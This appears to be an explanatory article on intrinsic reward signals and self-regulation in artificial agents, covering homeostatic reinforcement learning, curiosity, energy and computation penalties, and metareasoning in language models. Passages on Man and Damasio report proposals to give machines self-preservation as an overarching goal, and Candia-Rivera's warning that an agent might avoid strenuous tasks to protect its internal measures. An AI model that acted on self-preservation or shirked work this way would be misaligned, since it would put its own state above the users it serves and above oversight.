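# Intrinsic Utility Signals and Self-Regulation in Artificial Agents

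## What an intrinsic signal is and how it steers an agent

An intrinsic signal is a number that an artificial agent computes from its own state or experience and uses to choose or learn its behaviour. The number may measure how far the agent's battery charge is from a safe level, the resources an action uses, how fast the agent's predictions are improving, or how much control the agent has over its surroundings. An agent self-regulates when it adjusts its behaviour in response to such signals, without outside correction at each step. The subject draws on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), psychology, robotics and machine learning, and researchers in these fields disagree about what a signal ought to measure.

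A small wheeled robot in an empty office building might have a battery, a charging dock, a distance sensor and a blank map of the floor, but no assigned task. Any signal that steers it must then come from quantities it can work out for itself, such as the charge in its battery and the gaps in its map.

### The robot as a learning agent

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides time into steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. Here, the state is the battery reading, the robot's position and the map so far. The agent then picks an action, such as rolling one cell forward. One step later, it is in a new state and receives a single number, called the reward. The policy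 is the rule that links states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and learning changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

"More" means more over the long run. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Two robots with identical signals can behave differently if they have different discount rates. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a future reward is worth now. Suppose a robot can either map one new cell now, for a reward of 1, or head for the dock, for a reward of 3 that arrives on the tenth step. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.16, so the robot heads for the dock. With γ = 0.8, it is worth about 0.40, so the robot keeps mapping.

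The agent also has to credit the earlier moves that led to a reward at the end of a route. If docking gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the cell beside the dock has a value of 10, the cell before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes methods in which the agent learns to predict its return and treats a rise in the prediction as a reward. This reinforces moves towards the dock long before the robot arrives.

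Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. The robot's model might predict that moving forward from its current cell will lead to a wall, or that travelling two more corridors will lower its charge by five per cent. The robot can use these predictions to compare routes before it moves. The model is also a source of signals, since each wrong prediction gives information about the robot's own experience.

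### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot similar to the mapping robot, but its task is to collect empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 each time its battery runs out and it has to be rescued. The reward for cans is an extrinsic reward, which is a number supplied from outside the agent for success at a task someone else chose. The battery affects the total reward only through the penalty for a rescue, which the designers set relative to the reward for a can. If there were no cans, a robot that never moved would do as well as any other.

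The mapping robot's signal is intrinsic because the robot can compute it from its own readings and history. It needs no one to score it, even in a building its designer has never seen. The signal still depends on human choice, since a person wrote its formula.

Physical location is a poor guide to whether a reward is intrinsic or extrinsic. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward arriving from "the environment", but this doesn't make all reward extrinsic, because Sutton and Barto count as environment anything that the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's own motors and the computation of its rewards. In Barto's more specific account, the learning agent is one component of the robot, and another component, in the robot's "internal environment", issues the reward signals. Even praise from someone else becomes a reward signal only inside the creature that hears it.

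Other definitions differ on borderline cases. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic when it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of theories of behaviour, calls a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy, and extrinsic if it is a fixed function of states and actions, even when it arises inside the body, like the taste of sugar. By that test, a fixed reward for a full battery is extrinsic, while a bonus for actions that the policy makes unlikely is intrinsic. Barto argues from how evolution shapes rewards that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. Belikov's wider definition is more useful for comparing signals because it covers both battery levels and curiosity.

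### Signal, behaviour and goal

Saying that the robot "wants to charge" conflates a signal, a behaviour and a goal. The signal is a number, such as a five-point reduction in the battery gap. The behaviour is the robot's visible movement to the dock. A goal, if the robot has one, is something that it represents and plans towards, such as a stored location for the dock with a route attached.

An agent's behaviour, its signal and the goals it represents can easily differ. The robot may enter the north corridor because the dock is there or because the map is blank there, and an onlooker sees the same movement in both cases. A signal that rewards a full battery favours trips to the dock, but it equally favours never leaving the dock. A robot whose policy is a plain table (battery low, north corridor: go forward) can reach the dock without representing it as a destination.

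According to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received reward. This works for specifying a task, but it is too coarse to describe what goes on inside an agent, since the table-driven robot and a robot that plans its route may maximise the same sum. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* distinguishes three levels: one lasting objective at the top, temporary drives such as thirst below it, and goals such as walking to one of two wells at the bottom. How a signal gives rise to a represented goal is a separate problem that the mathematics of reward does not solve.

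### The regulation loop

The simplest self-regulation is a loop. Noba's *Drive States*, a psychology teaching text, illustrates it with a thermostat, which registers a difference between the room's temperature and a set point and switches on the heating or cooling until the difference is gone. For the robot, with a set point of 80 per cent charge, one pass runs as follows:

1. Measure: the battery reads 62 per cent.
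2. Compare: the gap to the set point is 18 points.
3. Act: the robot drives to the dock. The trip uses 4 points, so the gap widens to 22 before charging begins.
4. Measure again: after a spell on the dock the battery reads 75 and the gap is 5, so the robot stays where it is and the loop repeats.

At the third step, the robot's problem becomes harder than the thermostat's. Heating a cold room brings it closer to the set point from the start, but the robot must first widen its gap by using charge to reach the dock. A robot that always took the step that was best for its battery at that instant would never leave for the dock. The return solves this by adding up rewards over the whole trip.

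A signal can affect an agent's behavior by training its policy over many trips or by changing what it does immediately. Barto recounts a 1971 rat experiment by Mollenauer that separates these two effects. Rats that learned to run down an alley for food while hungry ran faster than rats that learned it while fed. When Mollenauer fed another group that had trained while hungry, those rats slowed immediately, before they could learn that food was now worth less. The robot's battery reading is part of its state, so a trained policy can likewise change the robot's behavior as soon as the reading drops.

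Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that it shares the system's structure. They concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate efficiently for survival. Because the theorem concerns an ideal regulator, a robot that regulates only well enough to keep working could do so with much less than a full world model.

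Mapping fits the loop less well because it has no set point. The robot can still compare its predictions with what it found, but there is no level at which it should stop. Barto illustrates the difference with two searches. A search for a particular website ends when the searcher finds the page, while a search for the best wine continues, at least in principle, until the searcher has tasted them all.

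### Measuring uncertainty and information

Signals for learning and control need a unit, and most researchers take theirs from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome Y whose possible values y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47, since the result is seldom a surprise.

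Conditional entropy, H(Y|Z) = −Σ p(y,z) log₂ p(y|z), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows Z. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Z reduced it:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

Suppose a cell on the robot's map is equally likely to be open or blocked, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. A reading from a perfect sensor removes all of it. A reading from a sensor that is right nine times in ten leaves about 0.47 bits, a reduction of about 0.53 bits. A signal for learning can reward the robot for exactly that reduction.

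The same formula measures control when the robot's action replaces Z and its next position replaces Y. In Belikov's example, a robot in an open cell has four equally likely and reliable moves, so its action provides 2 bits of information about its next position. Worse floors change this result.

| Floor | Entropy of next position | Entropy left once the action is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
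| Firm: every move works | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Dusty: half the time the wheels spin and the robot stays put | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Icy: the robot slides to a random neighbouring cell | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The next position is equally uncertain on all three floors, so a signal that rewarded only variety would have the same value on each. A signal for control is highest on the firm floor and zero on the ice. Empowerment, the best-known measure of control, is the largest value that this mutual information can reach over all ways of choosing actions. As Belikov points out, it depends on the place and the available actions, not on the policy the agent follows. It therefore fits poorly with the policy-based definition of "intrinsic", even though proponents of that definition offer empowerment as an example.

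### Origins in cybernetics and psychology

In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that regulated itself by changing its own wiring. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* describes how it responded to disturbances by changing its structure in steps until its behaviour kept a critical variable within limits. The machine had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and the current from each unit pushed on the magnets of the others. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a relay closed and a rotary switch changed the unit's connections to new values, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations. In one trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand. The magnet swung out of range, and three new settings failed before the fourth brought it back.

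Ashby called such a system "ultrastable". His definition, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, has two feedback loops. A fast loop acts on the environment, and a slow one changes how the system reacts, but only when certain variables leave their limits. In an animal, those would be the essential variables, which Di Paolo (2006) defines in lecture slides as the physiological quantities closely tied to survival, such as body temperature and blood sugar. The homeostat's slow loop used only a yes-or-no signal, which could start a search but carried no information about which setting to try next. Each additional unit would have multiplied the number of combinations by 25.

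Robert Woodworth, who brought the word "drive" into psychology, said "I got it from mechanics" (quoted in Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). In the 1940s, Clark Hull built a theory around drives. He held that bodily deficits produce drives such as hunger and thirst, that drives energise behaviour, and that whatever reduces a drive strengthens the behaviour that came before it. In his theory, anything that regularly precedes food or water also becomes rewarding, so all motivation traces back to a bodily need.

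Animals explore and solve puzzles even when doing so meets no bodily need. Nagel (2023) collects some of the evidence in *Knowledge and surprise*. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food at first ignored the food in their cage and explored their fresh bedding. Other rats, neither hungry nor thirsty, crossed a floor that gave painful shocks to reach new areas. Rhesus monkeys worked at a mechanical puzzle with six catches and levers until they could solve it with high accuracy, without any reward. Berlyne (1966) recalled in *Curiosity and Exploration* that, until about fifteen years earlier, the literature had overlooked such behaviour apart from a few isolated studies.

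A follower of Hull could answer that exploring became appealing because it had led to food in the past. Barto describes two replies from Berlyne and Robert White, whose critique appeared in 1959. The first is that young animals explore before they could have learned to associate exploring with food. The second is that an acquired reward loses its appeal unless food keeps following it, whereas exploring stays appealing without food.

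Other psychologists kept the idea of drive reduction but added new drives, such as drives to manipulate and to explore. White objected that this made the word "drive" meaningless. These drives do not correspond to any bodily deficit and have no clear moment of satisfaction, and an animal that seeks out novelty seems to be raising the drive, not lowering it. White instead proposed a general urge to deal effectively with the environment, which fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis", and so conceded that urgent bodily needs still come first. The experiments establish that exploration has some value of its own, but not whether the animal is after novelty, learning or control.

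The computer scientist A. Harry Klopf brought the dispute into machine learning by arguing in 1972 that organisms seek to maximise an internal variable and that balance is only a subgoal. Barto says this idea strongly influenced reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a designer can define reward as a fall in hunger or as surprise, and the same learning rule applies.

### What should the signal measure?

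The oldest proposal is that the signal should track how far bodily variables such as charge and temperature lie from their set points, because an agent that cannot keep them in range can do nothing else. A simpler proposal is to penalize the agent for every unit of energy, time or computation it uses. Researchers who follow Berlyne reward learning, or the novelty and surprise that tend to bring it, so their robots head for unmapped areas. Those closer to White reward control, so a robot prefers places where its actions reliably lead to many different outcomes. Some researchers, instead of choosing a quantity by hand, let evolution or a training process find whichever signal makes agents succeed. For language models, which have no battery to keep charged, the signal may be confidence, measured by the model's certainty about an answer or by how often its repeated attempts agree.

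## Keeping internal variables in balance

In standard reinforcement learning, a designer decides what each outcome is worth. Animals have no designer, so applying the same approach to them leads to a circular definition, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever they seek. In theories based on homeostasis, the body's upkeep of its essential variables, an outcome is rewarding when it brings those variables closer to their set points. This definition is not circular because physiologists can measure the variables.

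*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) expresses Hull's principle of drive reduction mathematically, as a reward that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Each variable that the body regulates has a current level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*. Drive combines all the deviations into one number:

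D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponent n makes large deviations count for more than small ones, and m compresses the total. If both are 2, drive is the straight-line distance from the set points. The homeostatic reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose that n = 4 and m = 2, and that an animal is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water. Its drive is √(6⁴ + 2⁴) = √1312, or about 36.2. It can now eat or drink.

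| Outcome | Remaining deficits (food, water) | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units of food | 4, 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 |
| Two units of water | 6, 0 | 36.0 | 0.2 |

The drink removes the animal's thirst completely but yields almost no reward, because hunger makes up most of the sum. If the animal had not been hungry, the same drink would have lowered its drive from 4 to 0 and yielded a reward of 4. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to experiments in which one need weakens another, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. The formula covers only needs that have set points, so an agent needs another rule to weigh them against curiosity.

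With n greater than m and both above 1, the formula also makes agents averse to risk. An animal with a single deficit of 4 gets a reward of 12 from two guaranteed units of food. A coin toss between nothing and four units gives the same amount of food on average, but an average reward of 8. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent chose between two compartments that supplied the same amount on average and learned to prefer the steadier one.

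An animal receives a negative reward when it overshoots a set point by more than its original deficit. If its only variable is 1 unit below the set point, adding one unit gives a reward of 1. Adding four units leaves the variable 3 above the set point, so drive rises from 1 to 9 and the reward is −8. Earlier models calculated reward by multiplying meal size by hunger, so a meal four times as large gave four times the reward. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by offering a slightly hungry animal larger and larger portions.

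### Why the agent has to discount

Over a whole path that ends at the set point, most of the terms in the sum of rewards cancel. If D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount rate, the agent's return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so as long as γ is below 1, it can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of its future drives. The policy that collects the most reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its set points, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main result.

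If γ is 1, the second term disappears and every path to the set point earns the same total reward. Suppose an agent starts with a drive of 10 and can take one of two routes. On the first, its drive falls to 4 and then to 0. On the second, it climbs to 16 before falling to 0. Without discounting, both routes earn 10, even if a drive of 16 is close to fatal. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 9.6 and the second 8.4.

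Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount the future. The proof supports a narrower claim, because the problem comes from rewarding *changes* in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would prefer the first route even without discounting, because the penalties on that route total 4 instead of 16. The warning against γ = 1 is still sound for designers who use the homeostatic reward.

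Heavy discounting causes the opposite problem. If drive is the size of the battery gap, the mapping robot's trip to its dock gives a reward of −4 (drive rises from 18 to 22), and charging gives a reward of 17 (drive falls from 22 to 5). If each takes one step, the robot leaves for the dock only when γ is above about 0.24. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the framework, describes similar detours inside the body. During an infection, a rise in temperature moves the body away from its temperature set point but helps bring immune signals back to theirs.

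### Acting before a deficit appears

Animals also prepare for disturbances that have not yet happened, which Hull's theory could not explain. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature was large on the first day and had faded by the eighth. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue alone, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm up in advance, even though this moved their temperature away from its set point when no ethanol had lowered it.

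Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with simulated agents that could start a warming response at the cue or do nothing. The agents learned to warm up because the return covers the whole day after the choice, and the early rise in temperature cancels part of the later fall. Unlike a thermostat that reacts only to the present temperature, a reinforcement learner can do this if something in its surroundings predicts the disturbance.

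The reward also has to come before the body has absorbed anything. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain bases its reward on an estimate, from taste and smell, of how the food or water will affect the body. This estimate can mislead, as in their model of very tasty food, which adds a fixed bonus T to the reward for each portion. With a squared drive, the bonus raises the level the agent maintains by T/(2K), where K is the amount each portion adds. With T = 4 and K = 2, the agent settles one unit above its set point and maintains that level as steadily as an agent without the bonus maintains the set point.

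Trial and error poses another danger, since an agent might have to nearly die to learn that a large deficit is bad. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point with no knowledge and moved one unit at a time. Long runs in the wrong direction were rare, and each step away from the set point brought an immediate punishment that made the agent less likely to repeat it. On average, the agents converged on the set point. The furthest any of them strayed in 1,500 steps was 61 units. Keramati and Gutkin present this as a way for animals to avoid extremes without experiencing them, but if 50 units had been fatal, at least one agent would have died while learning.

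### The satisfied agent

A robot whose only signal is the homeostatic reward can be expected to stay at its dock once it is fully charged, so the map of the building will remain blank.

Living things are seldom satisfied for long, because their internal levels fall all the time and the things that restore them lie in different places. Yoshida and colleagues point to simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies purely as a by-product of having to reach food. An agent with several needs must also explore while it exploits what it has already found. For example, it has to keep returning to a source of water while it searches for food. All of this depends on scarcity, which a robot with a permanent power supply does not face.

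Keramati and Gutkin concede that their theory applies only to rewards tied to a regulatory system, and list novelty among the rewards it leaves out. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a curiosity signal to help a homeostatic agent discover resources. The objection therefore shows that balance does not explain all behaviour, but balance can still come first when a variable nears its limit, as even White accepted.

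### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) make a more ambitious argument for homeostasis in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world needs an overarching goal of its own, which is to preserve itself. A robot that regulated its internal state to stay in working order would have a source of motivation and a way to judge its own behaviour. They think it might also have an equivalent of feelings.

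A robot whose owners keep it charged and repaired has no use for such a signal. Man and Damasio would therefore make robots more fragile, building them from soft materials with embedded sensors so that they could detect a cut in their skin and start a repair. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, quotes them as saying that a robot's basic goals and values would then be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". They offer no experiment to support this proposal. A machine could also learn useful behaviour from the state of its own body whether or not it felt anything.

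*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines vulnerability in a way that a program can satisfy, even without a fragile body. An agent is vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that looking after itself gets harder as it deteriorates. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move and so cannot fetch food. This loop is real inside the simulation, but the programmers could restore the agent's energy by editing a number, and the loop exists only because they wrote that rule, whereas a torn cable impairs a physical robot without one.

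Critics also object that the designer chooses the set points, which makes the resulting motives as external as any task reward. Yoshida and Man reply that these values are not arbitrary, because the agent's survival depends on them. Survival does depend on the limits of a physical battery, but much less on whether the target is 80 per cent or 60, or on the exponents in the drive formula. In their own simulations, Yoshida and Man picked the set point of 0 and the fatal limits of −1 and 1. Animals did not choose their set points either, and Keramati and Gutkin treat both set points and exponents as products of evolution. For regulation, where a set point comes from matters less than whether it matches what keeps the agent working.

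### When one agent's hunger counts for another

An agent that seeks only to preserve itself has no reason to help others. To address this, Man and Damasio propose an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and those of others. Yoshida and Man tested a simple version of this link.

Their first simulation has two agents, and only one of them, the Possessor, can reach food. At each step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets its partner's energy to high. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and a run ends when either agent has stayed low for ten steps. The experiment compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 runs of each:

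- The first had only its own drive.
- The second could also see its partner's energy.
- The third could not see it, but had half of its partner's drive added to its own.
- The fourth had both the sight and the added drive.

Only the third and fourth versions kept both agents going. Seeing a hungry partner made no difference by itself, because feeding it brought the Possessor no reward unless their drives were coupled. Drive is about 2.9 higher at low energy than at high energy. With coupling, feeding a hungry partner earns the Possessor half of that difference, or about 1.5. A well-fed Possessor that passes food also risks a drop in its own energy, but this lowers its reward by only about 0.3 on average. In the third version, the Possessor passed food often because it could not tell when its partner needed it, while in the fourth it did so more selectively.

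The pattern held when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor. It also held when both agents moved freely in a field, where one would bring food to its partner after an accident had immobilised the partner. Yoshida and Man then removed direct access to the partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, and applied the same decoder to its partner's. In the corridor, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor could only perceive its partner's state, about 2,150 when the drives were coupled, and between 2,600 and 2,800 with both perception and coupling.

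These results show that an agent's sharing another's need is enough to produce helping, while merely perceiving it is not. They do not show that self-preservation develops into concern for others, because Yoshida and Man built that concern into the drive with a weight of 0.5. The decoder works because both agents express their energy levels in the same way, which a robot and a person do not.

### From a formula to a working agent

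*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) describes what a full architecture might look like. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, and Candia-Rivera defines its artificial counterpart by its function. A measure of uncertainty or computing load can qualify, just as a battery level can, if it represents the system's condition relative to its limits and helps control what the system does. Software could therefore have artificial interoception. Some theorists would still not call such a system autonomous, because they tie autonomy to metabolism, and Candia-Rivera leaves that dispute open.

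The architecture has three modules. One keeps internal variables within their ranges, a second predicts threats to them over the coming steps, and a third explores to learn about the world and the agent's own workings. The modules' weights shift with circumstances, so exploration takes over when the agent is safe. In a dementia-care assistant, for example, the variables might include an estimate of the user's confusion. If the assistant predicted that confusion would rise, it would simplify or postpone the task.

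The first module subtracts a weighted internal cost from the task reward, so a large enough reward can still outweigh severe internal instability, as when the reward is 10 and the cost is 4. Candia-Rivera suggests that the subtraction may prevent this, but only a hard limit on action would, and the architecture adds one separately. Candia-Rivera also warns that an agent might protect its internal measures at the expense of its users, for instance by avoiding strenuous tasks. The proposal is conceptual, and its central prediction, that the three modules together achieve what no one or two of them can, has not yet been tested. Candia-Rivera outlines experiments that would test it by removing the modules singly and in pairs.

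Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, did run experiments, with a much simpler signal. Four simulated agents searched a grid of 24 by 36 cells for a hidden radio beacon. Each computed a motivational signal from its battery and the time elapsed:

M = 0.4 × (share of battery used) + 0.4 × (share of time used)

The agent subtracted 0.6 × M from its reward at every step, so the penalty was 0.24 per step when half its battery and half its time were gone. A higher M also made its choices less random. Shan and colleagues trained four kinds of learner for 1,200 episodes, with and without the signal, and averaged the results over 40 runs. Every kind learned faster with the signal, and the two that did not plan with a world model gained the most. In the sample runs they plot, agents with and without the signal ended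 up taking direct routes.

Shan and colleagues describe the signal as a feedback loop like hunger, but the agents can only move or hover, not recharge, so nothing they do lowers M during a mission. Their learned values also depend only on position, so they cannot learn one route for a full battery and another for a low one. The goal of the search also came from outside the agents, as a reward of 100 for locating the beacon. The signal that sped up learning was a penalty that grew until the mission ended.

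## Economy: charging the agent for energy, time and computation

The growing penalty in Shan and colleagues' search agents is an economy signal, an intrinsic signal that penalizes the agent for using energy, time or computation. Energy can also be a need with a set point, as it is for a robot that returns to its dock to recharge, but time and computation have no level to restore after they are used. An agent can still count how much of them it uses, so a designer can set a penalty for each unit.

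An agent's utility signal also needs to penalise thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012) point out in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* that an antelope would probably be eaten if it considered every escape route before running. A signal that measured only the quality of the chosen route would favour that delay. If the signal also penalises the time spent choosing, the agent can accept a slightly worse route in order to start earlier.

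An economy signal alone gives an agent no reason to act. A robot whose only signal was a penalty for each unit of energy it used would do best to stand still with its processor off. An economy signal therefore has to accompany another source of value, such as a task reward or a curiosity signal.

### Budgets, penalties and estimates

A hard budget stops the agent once it has used a fixed amount, such as 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The agent can't exceed the limit, but it faces no penalty for using tokens below it, so it may use all 8,000 on an easy question.

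A penalty reduces the agent's reward for every unit of a resource it uses. If the reward is the task reward minus λ times the number of tokens, the agent has a reason to finish early even when its budget is ample. However, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within any limit, and the result depends on λ, which sets how many tokens a correct answer is worth.

An agent can learn to estimate how much further effort would improve its result, then compare that improvement with the energy, time and computation required. Unlike a flat budget, this lets the agent treat hard and easy questions differently. However, learning the estimate requires training data, and a bad estimate leads the agent to use too much effort or too little. Many recent systems combine a learned estimate with a budget or a penalty.

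### When another thought is worth its price

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory behind such estimates in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. Its central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the penalty for the computations involved. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

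A computation that cannot change the decision is worthless, however much the agent would learn from it. Suppose the mapping robot knows that one route to its dock uses 10 units of charge, while another uses either 8 or 16 with equal probability. Without further calculation, it takes the first. Working out how much the second route uses would save 2 units half the time, an expected gain of 1, so the robot should do it if the calculation uses less than 1 unit. If the second route used either 11 or 13 units, the robot would take the first whatever it found, and any charge used on the calculation would be wasted.

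The same rule determines when a language model should stop reasoning. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the model has a 0.60 chance of being right if it answers immediately, and each further 1,000 tokens of reasoning subtracts 0.04 from the payoff.

| Extra tokens | Chance of a correct answer | Net gain from the last 1,000 | Total value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
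| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

The model should stop after 2,000 tokens, although another 1,000 would make it slightly more accurate. With a penalty of 0.06, it should stop after 1,000 tokens.

Looking one step ahead works here because each step helps less than the one before. If the first 1,000 tokens raised the chance only to 0.62 and the second raised it to 0.80, an agent that looked one step ahead would see a loss of 0.02 and stop, even though the two steps together would have gained 0.12. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes this short-sighted calculation as one of the standard approximations, since the exact value of computation is generally intractable. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a good reasoner that metareasons perfectly will often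 do worse than one that doesn't metareason at all, because both reach the same solution and the second uses less computation.

### Rational use of limited resources

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They build on bounded optimality, a standard from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always attainable. They use it to explain some human biases as results of strategies that make good use of limited time and brainpower.

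*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 12 million online games. For each position, it compared the move a chess engine chose after a very shallow search with the move the engine chose after a deep one. Players thought longer in positions where the deep search improved the move more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. The result doesn't show that players calculated the benefit of thinking longer, since a learned feel for critical positions would produce the same pattern.

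*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that evolving a resource-rational mind is itself an intractable problem. This counts against the claim that minds, or trained agents, use their resources optimally. But an agent's regulator can fall well short of optimal and still save more resources than it uses.

### A price on leaving the default

The value of computation treats each computation as an item with a known price. Ortega and Braun instead charge the agent for how far its choices move from a default policy p₀, which describes what it would do without deliberating. The agent chooses the probabilities p(x) of its options to maximise

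Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence of the new policy from the default, and β sets how cheap it is to diverge. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions: the cost of a change depends only on probability, costs add up when the agent makes a change in stages, and less probable outcomes cost more to bring about. The best policy is then

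p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As β grows, the agent comes to choose the best option every time. As β approaches 0, it keeps to its default.

Suppose the robot reaches a junction where it turns left or right equally often by default, and only the left turn, which has a utility of 1, leads to the dock. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the best policy is to turn left 73 per cent of the time. Its expected utility of 0.73, minus a divergence penalty of 0.11, gives a net value of 0.62. Keeping the default would give 0.50, and always turning left would give only 0.31, because the penalty would be 0.69. With β = 3, the robot should turn left 95 per cent of the time.

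The formula shows why an agent with few resources should act partly out of habit, and exactly how much. But divergence is a poor measure of computation. "Always turn left" diverges widely from the robot's default yet takes almost no work to execute, while a long calculation might end by confirming the default, which counts as zero divergence. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier paper in the same framework, left the link to ordinary computing time and memory for future work. Language-model researchers mostly measure computation by counting tokens instead.

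### Regulation inside language models

De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of computation into a training reward in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024). As Oh and Gobet (2025) explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, the reward is the amount by which a chain of reasoning raises the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.8 earns about 1.39 before the penalty, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.05. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the first gain would justify nearly 1,400 tokens and the second about 54. Models trained this way reasoned longer on hard problems than on easy ones. Only the token penalty is intrinsic, because the rest of the reward depends on an answer key.

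Models can regulate their computation to some extent without being charged for tokens. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave four DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables, two of which determined an outcome through a logical rule. A model could check the possible pairs one by one, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs each one ruled out. Elimination needs more bookkeeping but is more efficient when there are many pairs. The models shifted towards it as the number of variables grew. They shifted less, or hardly at all, for "exclusive or" rules, under which a single trial eliminates few pairs. The two models trained to reason at length also stayed highly accurate on these rules, while the two ordinary models got worse as the puzzles grew.

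The evidence from Hu and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that resource rationality emerges from long reasoning itself. The number of pairs and trials predicted the models' strategies only modestly (a pseudo-R² of 0.16), and they did not test whether each switch in strategy saved tokens. The models may have learned from human writing which method suits which kind of puzzle.

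Planning effort in advance is much harder for them. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models in 30 configurations on mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge, again with the regulation inside the model. Each model first attempted every problem once, to establish which it could solve and how many tokens each attempt took. It then received a pool of about 30 problems with half the tokens needed for all of them, and had to list which it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. A score of 0 matches a random order, and 1 matches a planner given every outcome and token count in advance.

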